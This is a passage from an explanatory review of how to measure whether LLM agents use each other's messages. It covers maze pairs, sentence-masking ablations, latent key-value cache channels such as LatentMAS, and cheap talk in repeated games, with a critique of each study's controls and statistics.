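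About half the models solved almost every maze when they could see all of it. About a third did significantly worse when the information was split across two copies of the map, so some of their difficulty came from combining the maps. Nearly all the models did even worse when they had to work with another instance of themselves. Pairs of o3 agents averaged 0.88 and pairs of grok-3-mini 0.90, but pairs of gpt-4.1 averaged 0.55 and pairs of gpt-4.1-mini 0.39.

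If a model can solve the maze from two half-maps but a pair of its copies cannot, the failure arises in the exchange rather than from an inability to combine the maps. The content of the messages may not be the cause, though. The pair also has to agree on each move and keep track of its position over many turns, whereas the lone agent could plan the whole route and then review it.

A conversation between two grok-3 agents shows how a receiver can read a fact and still misunderstand it. One agent wrote coordinates as row then column, without saying so. The other reversed the order and reported a wall at row 2, column 1 as "(1,2)". The first agent took this to mean row 1, column 2, which its own map showed as open. It accepted this as a correction and apologized, and the two then agreed to move down, into the actual wall. The agents were listening to each other, as the transcript suggests,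 but they didn't share a coordinate system.

Stronger models often prevented this kind of confusion at the start. In one example, o3 opened by listing every cell on its map and stating how it numbered the rows and columns, while gpt-4.1-mini's opening message described only the cells next to the starting position. Paired together, the two models scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did.

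Davidson and colleagues then tested the effect of the opening directly. They let o3 and a weaker model exchange a few messages, then replaced o3 with another copy of the weaker model. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the result compared with using two weak models from the start. Both conditions used the same models after the switch, so the difference must come from the earlier messages. o3 had seen only half the maze when it sent its first message, so it couldn't have given away a complete route.

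The experiment shows that the opening influenced the weaker agents, but not which part of it did. Davidson and colleagues emphasize the clear coordinates, but o3's message may also have contained more facts about the maze. Removing the explanation of the coordinates while keeping all the facts could separate the effects of the two.

### What a short message leaves out

Sometimes the format of a message prevents the sender from passing on the information it has. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) prove this for agents that can tell each other only which action they currently favor.

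Their example involves three hidden values, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. They have to choose between action 1 and action 0, and the probability that action 1 is correct is:

p = 0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

Alice speaks first. Since she doesn't know b₂, the last two terms average out to zero for her, and she favors action 1 if b₁ is +1. Bob can work out b₁ from her choice. With his own value, his estimate becomes 0.5 + b₁(0.20 + 0.15 b₂). The part in parentheses is 0.35 or 0.05, both positive, so Bob favors the same action as Alice whatever b₂ is. She learns nothing new from his reply and repeats her first choice. In a quarter of all cases, that choice differs from the one they would make if they pooled all three values.

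If they send probabilities instead, Bob's message reveals b₂. Suppose the three values are +1, −1 and +1. Alice reports 0.70 and Bob replies with 0.55. If b₂ had been +1, he would have replied with 0.85, so Alice knows that b₂ is −1. She adds the last term, gets 0.45 and correctly switches to action 0.

When the agents send only actions, Bob is listening to Alice, but his message contains no information about his own evidence. Removing it would not change what a sensible receiver does, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that Alice was ignoring him.

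Language models don't report probabilities this precisely. When Shi and colleagues asked models to state probabilities in the maze task, the results were often no better than when the models sent only their preferred action. The researchers then corrected the reports based on how often similar reports had been right, and this consistently improved the decisions of the models they tested. The improvement suggests that receivers could use the information once the numbers were reliable.

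### Removing one kind of sentence at a time

Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, tested which parts of a message matter by masking one kind of sentence at a time. Every agent saw the whole question, so their results are more about help with reasoning than about missing facts. Teams of three agents, using two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, worked on 4,133 problems involving math, general questions and code. There were five kinds of team. Two were chains in which each agent built on the previous agent's work, one was a debate with a judge, and two were groups that revised their answers together.

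GPT-4o sorted the agents' sentences into five categories, and its labels matched human labels 92% of the time. Before passing a response to the next agent, the program replaced every sentence from one category with a mask. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The averages give equal weight to each of the 30 combinations of team, subject and model.

| What the program masked | Responses containing it | Average change | Largest fall | Largest gain |
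|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 46–100% | +3.8 | −1.7 | +17.7 |
| Reasoning | 60–100% | −0.3 | −18.6 | +18.1 |
| Verification: checking the reasoning or answer | 0–44% | +1.2 | −18.1 | +23.3 |
| Reference to another agent's work | 0–50% | +1.6 | −38.7 | +26.0 |
| Statement that the answer is unchanged | 0–16% | +3.8 | −33.0 | +65.1 |

Chun and Ahmed conclude that removing reasoning and verification significantly reduces accuracy. Removing reasoning did so in some teams but not on average. The largest losses were in math, in a chain where one agent planned, the next solved the problem and the last reviewed the solution. Accuracy fell from 59% to 43% with one model and from 60% to 41% with the other. In a chain of three agents with identical instructions, removing the reasoning raised math accuracy from 33% to 48% with one model and from 35% to 53% with the other. These agents may have done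 better because they had to solve the problem themselves.

The largest changes in the last three rows are not credible as effects on all the problems. In one group working on general questions, about 1 response in 1,100 referred to another agent's work, so the program could have masked only about six responses. Yet the reported accuracy fell from 86% to 55% with masking, which would mean that over 200 of the 706 questions changed from right to wrong. The published figures may cover only the problems where the category appeared, or they may contain errors.

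As a control, the researchers masked a random stretch of text, which changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. They report only one such control for each combination of team, subject and model. The masked answers averaged about 25 characters and the masked reasoning more than 500, so one control can't match the length of both.

They also tried to recover the failed cases by running the teams again, rather than by restoring the deleted text. The new instructions told agents to include reasoning, verification, and a reference to any earlier response. If the program didn't find the required headings, it prompted the agent to revise its response up to three times. Among cases that had been right before masking and wrong afterward, 66% were right on the new run, with a high of 86% for one kind of team in math. Among cases wrong both before and after masking, 12% were right on the new run.

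The 66% is hard to interpret because the teams had already solved those problems once without the new instructions. Running them again without masks might have recovered just as many. The 12% is more informative, but the agents' outputs were partly random, so some of those cases would have been right on a second attempt without the new instructions. The researchers didn't rerun the cases that had been right throughout, so we don't know whether the new instructions would have made any of them wrong.

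### When messages repeat each other

Masking one part of a message can also understate that part's importance. In one of Chun and Ahmed's examples, an agent answers a question about an investment with "$90" and then explains the calculation. The program masks the answer, but the explanation still ends by multiplying 30 by 3 to get 90, so the receiver can read the answer there. Its behavior may not change even if it relies entirely on what it is told. The small effect of masking answers therefore doesn't show that agents ignore them.

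The same problem arises when two agents send the same fact. Suppose a receiver is right 90% of the time if it knows a deadline and 50% of the time if it doesn't, and two messages give the deadline. Removing both messages lowers accuracy by 40 points, but removing only one has no effect because the receiver still gets the deadline from the other. An experimenter who removed only one message at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

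One solution is to average what each message adds over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value. Here, whichever message comes first adds 40 points and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 20. But the number of combinations doubles with every extra message, so experimenters can test them all only when there are few messages.

Testing messages individually can also overstate their combined effect. If the receiver needs two facts and each message contains one of them, removing either message lowers the score by the full 40 points. The two losses add up to 80, although removing both messages would lower the score by only 40.

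When information is divided among agents, each fact starts with only one of them. But copies accumulate once agents broadcast their data or summarize what others have told them. To test whether a receiver uses a fact, an experimenter has to change every copy, including totals and conclusions that reveal it indirectly. Changing only one copy would create a contradiction, and the test would measure how the receiver resolves it.

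### Labeling transcripts and changing messages

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures in agents' transcripts into categories, one of which is "ignored other agent's input". An agent that considers a suggestion and rightly rejects it may appear to have ignored it, so the frequency of this label is not an estimate of how often agents ignore each other's input.

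Other patterns in transcripts are also hard to interpret. In the preprint of *SILO-BENCH*, teams working on the hardest tasks never succeeded when one agent received far more messages than the rest, but succeeded 33% of the time otherwise. The researchers conclude that such informal leaders become overwhelmed and hurt the team. But leaders may be more likely to emerge in teams that were going to fail anyway, for example because they were larger.

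In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead edit one agent's text and trace how errors and useful insights spread through the network. This can reveal indirect influence, such as an error that reaches a third agent only because a second one repeats it. Repetition complicates these results too, because an agent that receives the edited text may also receive the original fact by another route.

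| Study | Changes messages? | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Vary the team and channel, then classify the logs |
| Davidson and colleagues, pairs and lone agents | No | Change which agent holds the information |
| Davidson and colleagues, switching models | Yes | Replace the opening of the conversation |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Restrict what agents can send and correct their probabilities |
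| Chun and Ahmed | Yes | Mask one category of sentence |
| Cemri and colleagues | No | Label failures in transcripts |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Edit one agent's text and follow the effects |

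## Messages sent as internal states instead of text

Chun and Ahmed could read every sentence they masked, but nobody can read the messages in a latent channel, which passes on a model's internal numerical states instead of words. Sending these states saves the time it takes to generate text. They may also carry more information, since text leaves out the words the model rated as likely but didn't pick. This extra information helps only if the receiver uses it.

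### How LatentMAS passes a message

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and processes it through a stack of layers. The output of the last layer is called the hidden state. Normally the model uses it to pick the next token, turns that token back into a vector and continues from there. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced a system called LatentMAS that skips the token. In its sequential version, four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

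1. The planner processes the question and its own instructions.
2. The program takes the planner's last hidden state, multiplies it by an alignment matrix to make it resemble an ordinary input vector, and feeds it back to the model. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, often 40. Zou and colleagues call the resulting states latent thoughts.
3. At every step, each layer of the model stores two vectors, a key and a value, which it consults when processing later steps. Together these form the key-value cache. The program places the planner's whole cache in front of the critic's, layer by layer.
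4. The critic and refiner do the same, and the solver writes the final answer as text.

The receiver uses the cache as if it had already processed the contents itself. This works without extra training because all the agents are the same model and their caches have the same format. The cache also covers the sender's prompt, so the message includes the question and the sender's instructions as well as its latent thoughts.

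Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks. They report that the sequential version averaged 14.6% higher accuracy than a single model and 2.8% higher than the same team exchanging text, while using 70.8% fewer tokens than the text team and running about four times as fast. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, one latent step of Qwen3-4B can hold as much information as about 236 tokens of text, and that an agent that receives the sender's cache produces the same output as if it had been given the sender's outputs directly. Both theorems concern what reaches the receiver, not whether the receiver uses it, and a model can have a whole document in its context window without using it.

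### Why nobody can read the message

A key-value cache stores numerical vectors instead of words. *Thought Blocks* (2026), which proposes a more compact latent message, found that the cache LatentMAS loads while writing its answer with Qwen3-8B averages 58 megabytes. It also notes that people can't read such messages directly and suggests that systems needing an audit trail send some of their messages as text.

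Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode", in which each agent also writes a text response from the same context. They graded these texts by hand for 100 math problems. The text was correct for 77 of the 80 problems with a right final answer and wrong for 18 of the 20 with a wrong one. They conclude that the text reliably reflects the latent thoughts. But the text is a second output from the same model on the same problem, not a translation of those thoughts. Easy problems will tend to produce correct text and correct answers, and hard ones errors in both, even if the latent thoughts have no effect.

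Researchers can read a text transcript for clues about where a problem might be, as when the two grok-3 agents confused rows and columns. When agents exchange internal states instead, researchers have to rely entirely on behavioral tests.

### Replacing the message before it arrives

To intervene on a message in LatentMAS, Zhang and Emu replace the sender's entries in the cache that the receiver starts with, and leave alone the entries that the receiver adds itself. They test the real message, no message, a mismatched message and a self-generated one, and define five measures:

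| Measure | Formula | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signaling (PS) | I(M; X) | Whether the message M reveals a fact X about the sender, mainly whether the sender's own answer is right |
| Positive listening (PL) | Average D(P_real, P_none) | Whether the arrival of a message changes the receiver's predictions |
| Causal influence of communication (CIC) | Average D(P_real, P_mismatched) | Whether it matters which problem the message is about |
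| Content-attributable gain | U_real − U_mismatched | The content effect on accuracy |
| Self-substitution gap | U_real − U_self | What a second agent adds to accuracy |

I is mutual information, D is Jensen-Shannon divergence, P is the receiver's probability distribution over its next token, and U is the receiver's average score. This version of CIC compares two particular messages, while the one Lowe and colleagues used covers every symbol the sender might have sent.

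The procedure includes checks on the software. If the program hides the message from the receiver, the difference between the effects of real and mismatched messages must disappear. If the program replaces a mismatched message with the real one, CIC and the content effect must be zero.

### How two effects can cancel

The total effect of the channel on accuracy splits into the effect of a mismatched message and the content effect:

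U_real − U_none = (U_mismatched − U_none) + (U_real − U_mismatched)

Zhang and Emu measured both parts for LatentMAS on GSM8K, on MATH-500 (competition math) and on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).

| Change in accuracy, in points | Total effect | Effect of a mismatched message | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
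| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, a message about the wrong problem lowers Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.17 points, and relevant content recovers 5.17 of them. A test that only switched the channel on and off would therefore show almost no effect. On MATH-500, the same model gains 15 points from the channel, but more than half of that gain remains when the message is about another problem. The sender's instructions, which are part of every cache, may account for some of what remains, and the extra computation may also help.

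The samples are small. The Qwen3-4B results cover 100 problems from GSM8K, 80 from ARC-Challenge and 60 from MATH-500, and the Qwen3-8B results cover 60, 40 and 40. With 40 problems, one answer is worth 2.5 points. The researchers ran the GSM8K and ARC-Challenge tests two or three times but MATH-500 only once. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the 95% confidence intervals of both parts exclude zero. On MATH-500, the interval for the content effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points for Qwen3-4B and includes zero for Qwen3-8B. Zhang and Emu's standard for a negligible effect was an interval entirely within 1 point of zero, and none of the content effects on these two benchmarks met it. The results leave open whether content matters for Qwen3-8B.

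### A message the receiver writes for itself

The content effect can be split again to see whether a second agent was needed:

U_real − U_mismatched = (U_self − U_mismatched) + (U_real − U_self)

For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the receiver scored 5.17 points higher with the sender's message than with a mismatched one. With its own message, it scored 7.17 points higher than with the mismatched one. The 2-point difference between the sender's message and the receiver's own could be due to chance. The relevant content helped, but there is no sign that it had to come from another agent.

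For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the sender's message beat the receiver's own by 10 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 20, although the content effect was only 1.88. Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value even when the content effect is small. However, the equation is then 1.88 = −8.12 + 10.00, so the receiver's own message did about 8 points worse than the sender's message about a different problem. It also did no better than no message at all. Most of the sender's advantage therefore can't have come from advice about the problem at hand. It may have come from something common to all the sender's messages, such as the instructions in its cache. It may also be partly luck, since 10 points on 40 problems is only four answers.

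### Why a shift in the first token says little about accuracy

Measuring PL and CIC at the first token of the receiver's response takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to write the rest. Zhang and Emu found that how much the message changed the first token didn't predict its effect on accuracy. In several runs with Qwen3-4B, the first token depended strongly on the message, but accuracy on GSM8K or ARC-Challenge wasn't reliably higher. On MATH-500, accuracy rose even in runs where the first token hardly changed.

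One likely reason is that the receiver could write up to 2,048 tokens, and the first is often only an opening word. If a message makes the receiver start with "First" instead of "Okay", the divergence can be close to its maximum while the calculation stays the same. Another message might leave the opening unchanged and alter a number 300 tokens later. Divergence also doesn't distinguish a shift toward the right answer from a shift away from it. The researchers also define a version that measures divergence along a fixed reference response. This covers later tokens, but the receiver might never have written that response.

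### A larger test with and without private facts

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested the same cache transfer with 500 problems per condition and five runs on each standard benchmark. They fixed their analysis plan in advance. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K was 93.68% whether the cache was real or mismatched. With the mismatched cache, accuracy was 0.36 points higher on ARC-Challenge and 0.40 points lower on a set of medical exam questions. Neither difference was significant. Relevant content raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K by 1.52 points (90% interval, 1.08 to 1.96).

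In both experiments, relevant content helped Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, though the benefit was smaller in the larger experiment. The larger experiment also doesn't support the negative content effect that Zhang and Emu estimated for Qwen3-8B. Its intervals reflect repeated runs on the same 500 problems, so they understate how much the results might vary with other problems. An accuracy of 94% also leaves little room for improvement, and the larger experiment didn't include MATH-500, where the smaller experiment had shown the largest gains.

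On the medical questions, Cheng and colleagues also replaced every number in the cache with zero. Accuracy fell by 14.7 points, compared with 0.4 points for the mismatched cache. The receiver needed a cache of normal form, but it hardly mattered which problem the cache was about. An experimenter who had used only zeros would have attributed almost 15 points of accuracy to the sender's latent thoughts.

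These results could mean that the channel carries nothing useful or that the receiver doesn't need help. To distinguish these, Cheng and colleagues gave the sender a short list that paired four made-up names with made-up words. The receiver had to say which name went with a given word without seeing the list. Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs when it received the real cache. Its score fell to 24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, when the cache came from a similar list that didn't contain the answer.

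With a mismatched cache, the receiver scored 11%. It was following the wrong list, and about 64% of its answers matched the answer to the other problem. The channel can therefore carry exact facts, and the receiver will use them when it can't get them any other way. On a math problem, both agents already have the question, so the sender can tell the receiver little that it couldn't work out alone.

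A channel may not deliver private facts even when the task requires them. The researchers gave the same test to two other systems. C2C uses a trained network to convert one model's cache into a form another model can use. Its receiver scored 23.0% with the real message and 22.7% with a mismatched one. KVComm passes on only some of the layers, 11 of 36 in this test, and scored 31.6% with the real message and 22.6% with a mismatched one. Each result applies to a single configuration of the system.

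*LatBridge* (2026) applies the same idea in steps, replacing from 10% to 100% of a message with parts of a message about another problem of the same type. In two tests with Llama models as receivers, replacing the whole message lowered the score from 10.0% to 0.8% in one and from 21.8% to 6.5% in the other.

### Swapping a fact between diffusion models

The clearest evidence that a receiver can follow the content of a latent message comes from diffusion language models, which start with a masked text and fill it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, the sender compresses its unfinished state into four vectors of 128 numbers each. The researchers trained a small adapter to write and read these vectors but left the models unchanged.

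In the first task, two agents each held some of the facts in a chain of two to four lookups, and the receiver had to give the final result. A small model, Tiny-A2D, scored 8.6% with no message, 72.9% with the real message and 9.3% with a mismatched one. The content effect was 63.6 points (interval 61.5 to 65.8). The receiver also stayed near chance when random numbers, zeros or its own message replaced the sender's message, so it needed the information from the sender.

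The researchers then changed one of the sender's facts and kept everything the receiver knew the same. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer implied by the new fact in 72.9%. The latter figure equals the accuracy with real messages because the test problems come in pairs that differ only in the sender's fact, and swapping the fact turns each problem into its partner. The two results are therefore not independent, but the swap shows directly that the receiver's answers followed the sender's fact, which a gain in accuracy alone would not.

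Two other tests used a larger model, Dream-7B. In one, the receiver knew which of ten codes it needed and the other agent held the list of codes, so the task required a request and a reply. Accuracy was 100% with real messages, 9.8% with none and 0% with mismatched ones. It was only 10.8% when the agents exchanged messages once, just before the answer, because the agent with the list hadn't learned in time which code to send.

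The other test used school science questions with eight options. Each question depended on two facts, and each agent held one of them.

| Messages to the receiver | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| Real, four exchanges | 80.8% |
| Mismatched, four exchanges | 46.8% |
| Real, one exchange just before the answer | 87.8% |

Here the equation for the total effect gives 8.2 = −25.8 + 34.0. The large loss from mismatched messages probably has to do with how the researchers trained the adapter. Both agents saw the question and the options, and the training encouraged messages from which a classifier could recover the correct option. A message may therefore carry the sender's suggested answer instead of its fact. If so, a mismatched message would contain a wrong answer, and the receiver would often accept it, much as agents in a debate adopt a peer's stated answer.

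The single late exchange beat four exchanges by 7 points. The researchers suggest that early messages disturbed each agent while it was still working on its own fact. They found that an adapter trained for one task gave no detectable benefit on others, so these results show what a channel can be trained to carry for a particular task.

### Removing parts of LatentMAS

*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, a 2026 workshop paper by other researchers, tests LatentMAS on three benchmarks by removing one component at a time. In math and science, the system did at least as well without any transfer between agents as with it. On code, LatentMAS outperformed a single agent, but a team that exchanged text did much better than both. Comparing a team with a single agent doesn't isolate the effect of the messages, because the team also has more instructions and more computation.

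*LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates these factors. In one condition, the final agent receives the other agents' cached instructions but none of their latent thoughts. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Team instructions only | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Team instructions and latent thoughts (LatentMAS) | 72.9% | 64.2% |
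| Team that exchanges text | 80.6% | 83.0% |

The instructions alone raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, but adding the latent thoughts lowered it by more than that. Most of the drop came from coding benchmarks. On HumanEval+, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 81.7% with the instructions alone and 29.9% with LatentMAS, which produced many programs that didn't run or that the scoring software couldn't parse.

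This conflicts with the workshop paper's result on code, and even more with the original result of Zou and colleagues, who report 80.5% for LatentMAS on the same benchmark with the same model. The single-agent scores differ too. On medical questions, Zou and colleagues report 53.0% for Qwen3-8B alone and 75.3% with LatentMAS, while Yang and colleagues measured 75.3% for the model alone. The details of the setup clearly have a large effect on the scores, and part of the reported advantage over a single model may be due to a weak baseline.

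The alignment matrix may explain some of the damage. Some models, including Qwen3-4B, use the same table of numbers to turn tokens into vectors and to turn hidden states back into tokens. In these models, the matrix is almost exactly the identity matrix, so it barely changes a vector. Qwen3-8B uses two separate tables, and Yang and colleagues found that the matrix converts poorly between them, with a relative error of 92%. Removing the matrix restored most of the model's lost accuracy. The workshop paper also reports no significant loss on any benchmark when the identity replaced the matrix, and on code even a random matrix with similar mathematical properties did better than the alignment matrix. But Zou and colleagues report that the alignment matrix raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tasks.

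Zou and colleagues ran an ablation in which agents kept their latent thoughts but communicated in text. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. However, each agent could pass on only the last 128 tokens of its text, while the latent version passed on the entire cache. The comparison shows that a full cache works better than a short excerpt, but not whether the receiver uses the latent thoughts.

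### What the states encode

Researchers also study latent messages with probes, which they train to predict some property from a model's internal states. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, another 2026 workshop paper, applied probes to a four-agent system working on math, science and code. The probes identified almost perfectly which task the agents were doing and which role each agent had. They also partly predicted whether the answer would be right, but they did this equally well with a single agent, so that information comes from the model itself and not from collaboration. Different agents' states also contained much the same information, which would help explain why a second agent often adds little.

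A successful probe is evidence of signaling, because it shows that a classifier trained on labeled examples can extract a fact from the states. The receiving agent has had no such training and may process the same states without using that fact. Zhang and Emu therefore measure what they can decode from a message (PS) separately from the receiver's response. Lowe and colleagues found the same gap between signaling and listening in their game-playing agents.

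The properties that are easiest to decode may also be the least useful to the receiver. A probe can identify the task because the sender has processed the question, but in LatentMAS the receiver has the question too. Yang and colleagues found that a question's broad subject remained detectable in the latent thoughts, while information about its narrower topic faded faster over successive steps.

Attention weights, which show how much weight a model gives each earlier position, come closer to measuring the receiver's response. *HyLaT* (2026), which combines latent and text messages, reports that in the second round of an exchange, agents attended mainly to the other agent's latent tokens when producing their own. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a causal explanation. A position can receive a lot of attention but have little effect on the answer, for instance if the vector stored there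 would be nearly the same for any problem. To show that the receiver uses a decodable fact, an experimenter has to change that fact in the message and see whether the answer changes to match, as happened with the diffusion models' lookups.

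## Non-binding messages in repeated games

In most of the experiments so far, the agents worked toward the same result, so a receiver had little reason to doubt a message. If each agent tries to maximize its own score, a sender may gain by misleading the receiver, and the receiver may do better to ignore the message. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything.

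### Why talk can be informative or empty

Suppose a sender knows a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a receiver has to guess it. The receiver wants the guess to be correct, but the sender wants it to be 0.1 too high. The receiver can't trust an exact report, because the sender would add 0.1 to it.

The two can still communicate roughly. Suppose the sender says "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The receiver's best guesses are then the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Senders with lower numbers therefore prefer to say "low" and those with higher numbers "high", so nobody gains by lying. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions, messages in equilibrium always take this form. The sender reveals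 only which interval the number is in. (In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.)

The same game also has an equilibrium in which messages carry no information. If the sender chooses words without regard to the number, the receiver should ignore them and guess 0.5. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to choose words carefully. *Signaling Games* (2007) calls this a babbling equilibrium. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that every cheap-talk game has one, and that messages can be informative only if the players' interests overlap to some extent. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible.

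Game theory doesn't settle whether a particular pair of agents will respond to each other's messages, even if both are perfectly rational. Language models may also respond to a message for non-strategic reasons.

### Ten rounds with and without messages

Lorè and colleagues had pairs of agents play four games for ten rounds. In each round, both agents chose A or B at the same time. The table shows the points an agent earned.

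| | Both choose A | Agent B, partner A | Agent A, partner B | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmony | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent earns more by choosing B whatever its partner does, although both agents earn more if both choose A than if both choose B. In Snowdrift, an agent does best by choosing the opposite of its partner's choice, and in Stag Hunt by matching it. In Harmony, A is always the better choice.

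Four open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each played against a copy of themselves. Each game was described in six ways, for example as a contest between firms or a decision between friends. For each combination of model, game and description, 100 pairs played with messages and 100 without, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

In games with messages, each agent wrote one short sentence, without seeing the other's, before either chose an action. The instructions described messages as non-binding and told agents not to reveal which action they would choose. An agent could express a general aim, such as mutual benefit, but not announce "I will play A".

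The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next.

| Rate of switching | Without messages | With messages | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 83.2 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 73.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 14.5 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 8.3 |
| Average | 63.8% | 18.9% | 44.9 |

Of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, 71 showed significantly less switching with messages and five showed significantly more. In all five, Gemma or Falcon played as friends or colleagues. Qwen and Granite switched significantly less with messages in all 48 of their combinations and account for 87% of the average reduction.

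Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched their choice after every round, even in Harmony, where choosing B always earns fewer points. An agent that picks A with the same probability p every round, independently of earlier rounds, would switch with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%. The researchers suggest that the models may tend to avoid repeating the letter they last wrote. If so, much of the messages' effect was to interrupt this pattern, which other text might also have done.

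With messages, agents mostly settled on A, which was always the mutually beneficial action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents chose A in 72% of rounds, up from 42% without messages, and average earnings rose from 2.34 to 2.74 points per round. However, A also always came first in the instructions, and the researchers never swapped the labels, so some of this increase could reflect a preference for the letter A or the first option.

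The conditions also differed in more than the messages agents received. Agents in the message condition had longer instructions, which told them to evaluate messages critically, and they wrote a sentence of their own every round. Any of these differences could affect switching even if the agents ignored the messages they received.

### Changing one message in a saved game

To isolate the effect of the latest message, the researchers took 20 saved games with messages from each combination and returned to the moment before each action, which gave them 38,400 decisions. They changed only the current message and its label, then read the model's probabilities for A and B. The agent had to answer with a single letter, so its first token was the action itself. This avoids the problem Zhang and Emu found in latent channels, where the first token was often an opening word.

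Expected switching is the chance that choices drawn independently from these probabilities in two consecutive rounds would differ. The table shows how much each kind of text reduced expected switching compared with deleting the current message. A negative number means that expected switching increased.

| Text before the action | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.94 | 4.40 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
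| Agent's own message, labeled as the partner's | 13.13 | 5.37 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Partner's message, labeled as the agent's own | 4.38 | 1.27 | −0.50 | −2.10 |
| Agent's own message, labeled as its own | 4.73 | 1.59 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Unrelated text, without a partner label | 7.39 | 4.82 | −0.63 | 2.42 |
| Unrelated text, labeled as the partner's | −8.19 | −0.52 | −6.38 | −10.92 |

The content of the text affected Qwen's expected switching, which was 21.12 points lower with a real message than with unrelated text under the same partner label. Unrelated text increased expected switching by 8.19 points, so the presence effect was a net reduction of 12.94 points.

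The content effect may be inflated, though. The unrelated text consisted of four statements such as "The sky is blue", which would be bizarre in the middle of a negotiation. An agent might reasonably conclude that a partner who sends one is unpredictable. A message from another game would have been a better control, since it wouldn't make the partner look erratic.

The label naming the text's source also affected Qwen's expected switching, and its effect depended on the text. The partner's words reduced switching by 12.94 points when the prompt attributed them to the partner, but by only 4.38 points when it attributed them to Qwen. The unrelated text reduced switching by 7.39 points without the partner label, but increased it by 8.19 points with the label.

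When a message was labeled as the partner's, it made almost no difference whether the partner or Qwen itself had written it. The receiver could therefore replace the message with its own, in the sense used for latent channels, and there is no sign that the second agent added anything. But the partner was another copy of Qwen with the same instructions and record of play, so the two probably wrote similar messages. A partner that used a different model or had private information might have been harder to replace.

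### How Granite could respond to messages but not to the latest one

Messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points over whole games, but deleting only the latest message had almost no effect. Both results can be correct because the deletion test used saved games in which Granite had already played with messages and usually settled on one action. When the researchers deleted the message in round six, the earlier messages, the earlier actions and the instructions about messaging stayed in the context window.

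Suppose the first message leads an agent to choose A, and the agent then keeps choosing A because it sees a run of A's in its record. Deleting any later message would change nothing, but without messages from the start, the agent might begin alternating. Lorè and colleagues give similar possible explanations, including that earlier messages or the agent's own writing influence its choices. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could keep the messaging instructions and have agents write messages as usual, but never deliver them. If Granite still switched rarely, the received messages would not have been the cause.

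The near-zero result also doesn't show that Granite ignored its partner's latest message, because expected switching treats A and B alike. If a message lowers an agent's probability of choosing A from 90% to 10% in every round, expected switching stays at 18%. CIC would detect the change because it compares the probabilities of the actions.

### Uncertain choices and shifting preferences

An agent can switch because it is undecided in each round or because its preference changes between rounds. If p and q are its probabilities of choosing A in two consecutive rounds, expected switching splits exactly into two parts:

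p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (q − p)² + [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]

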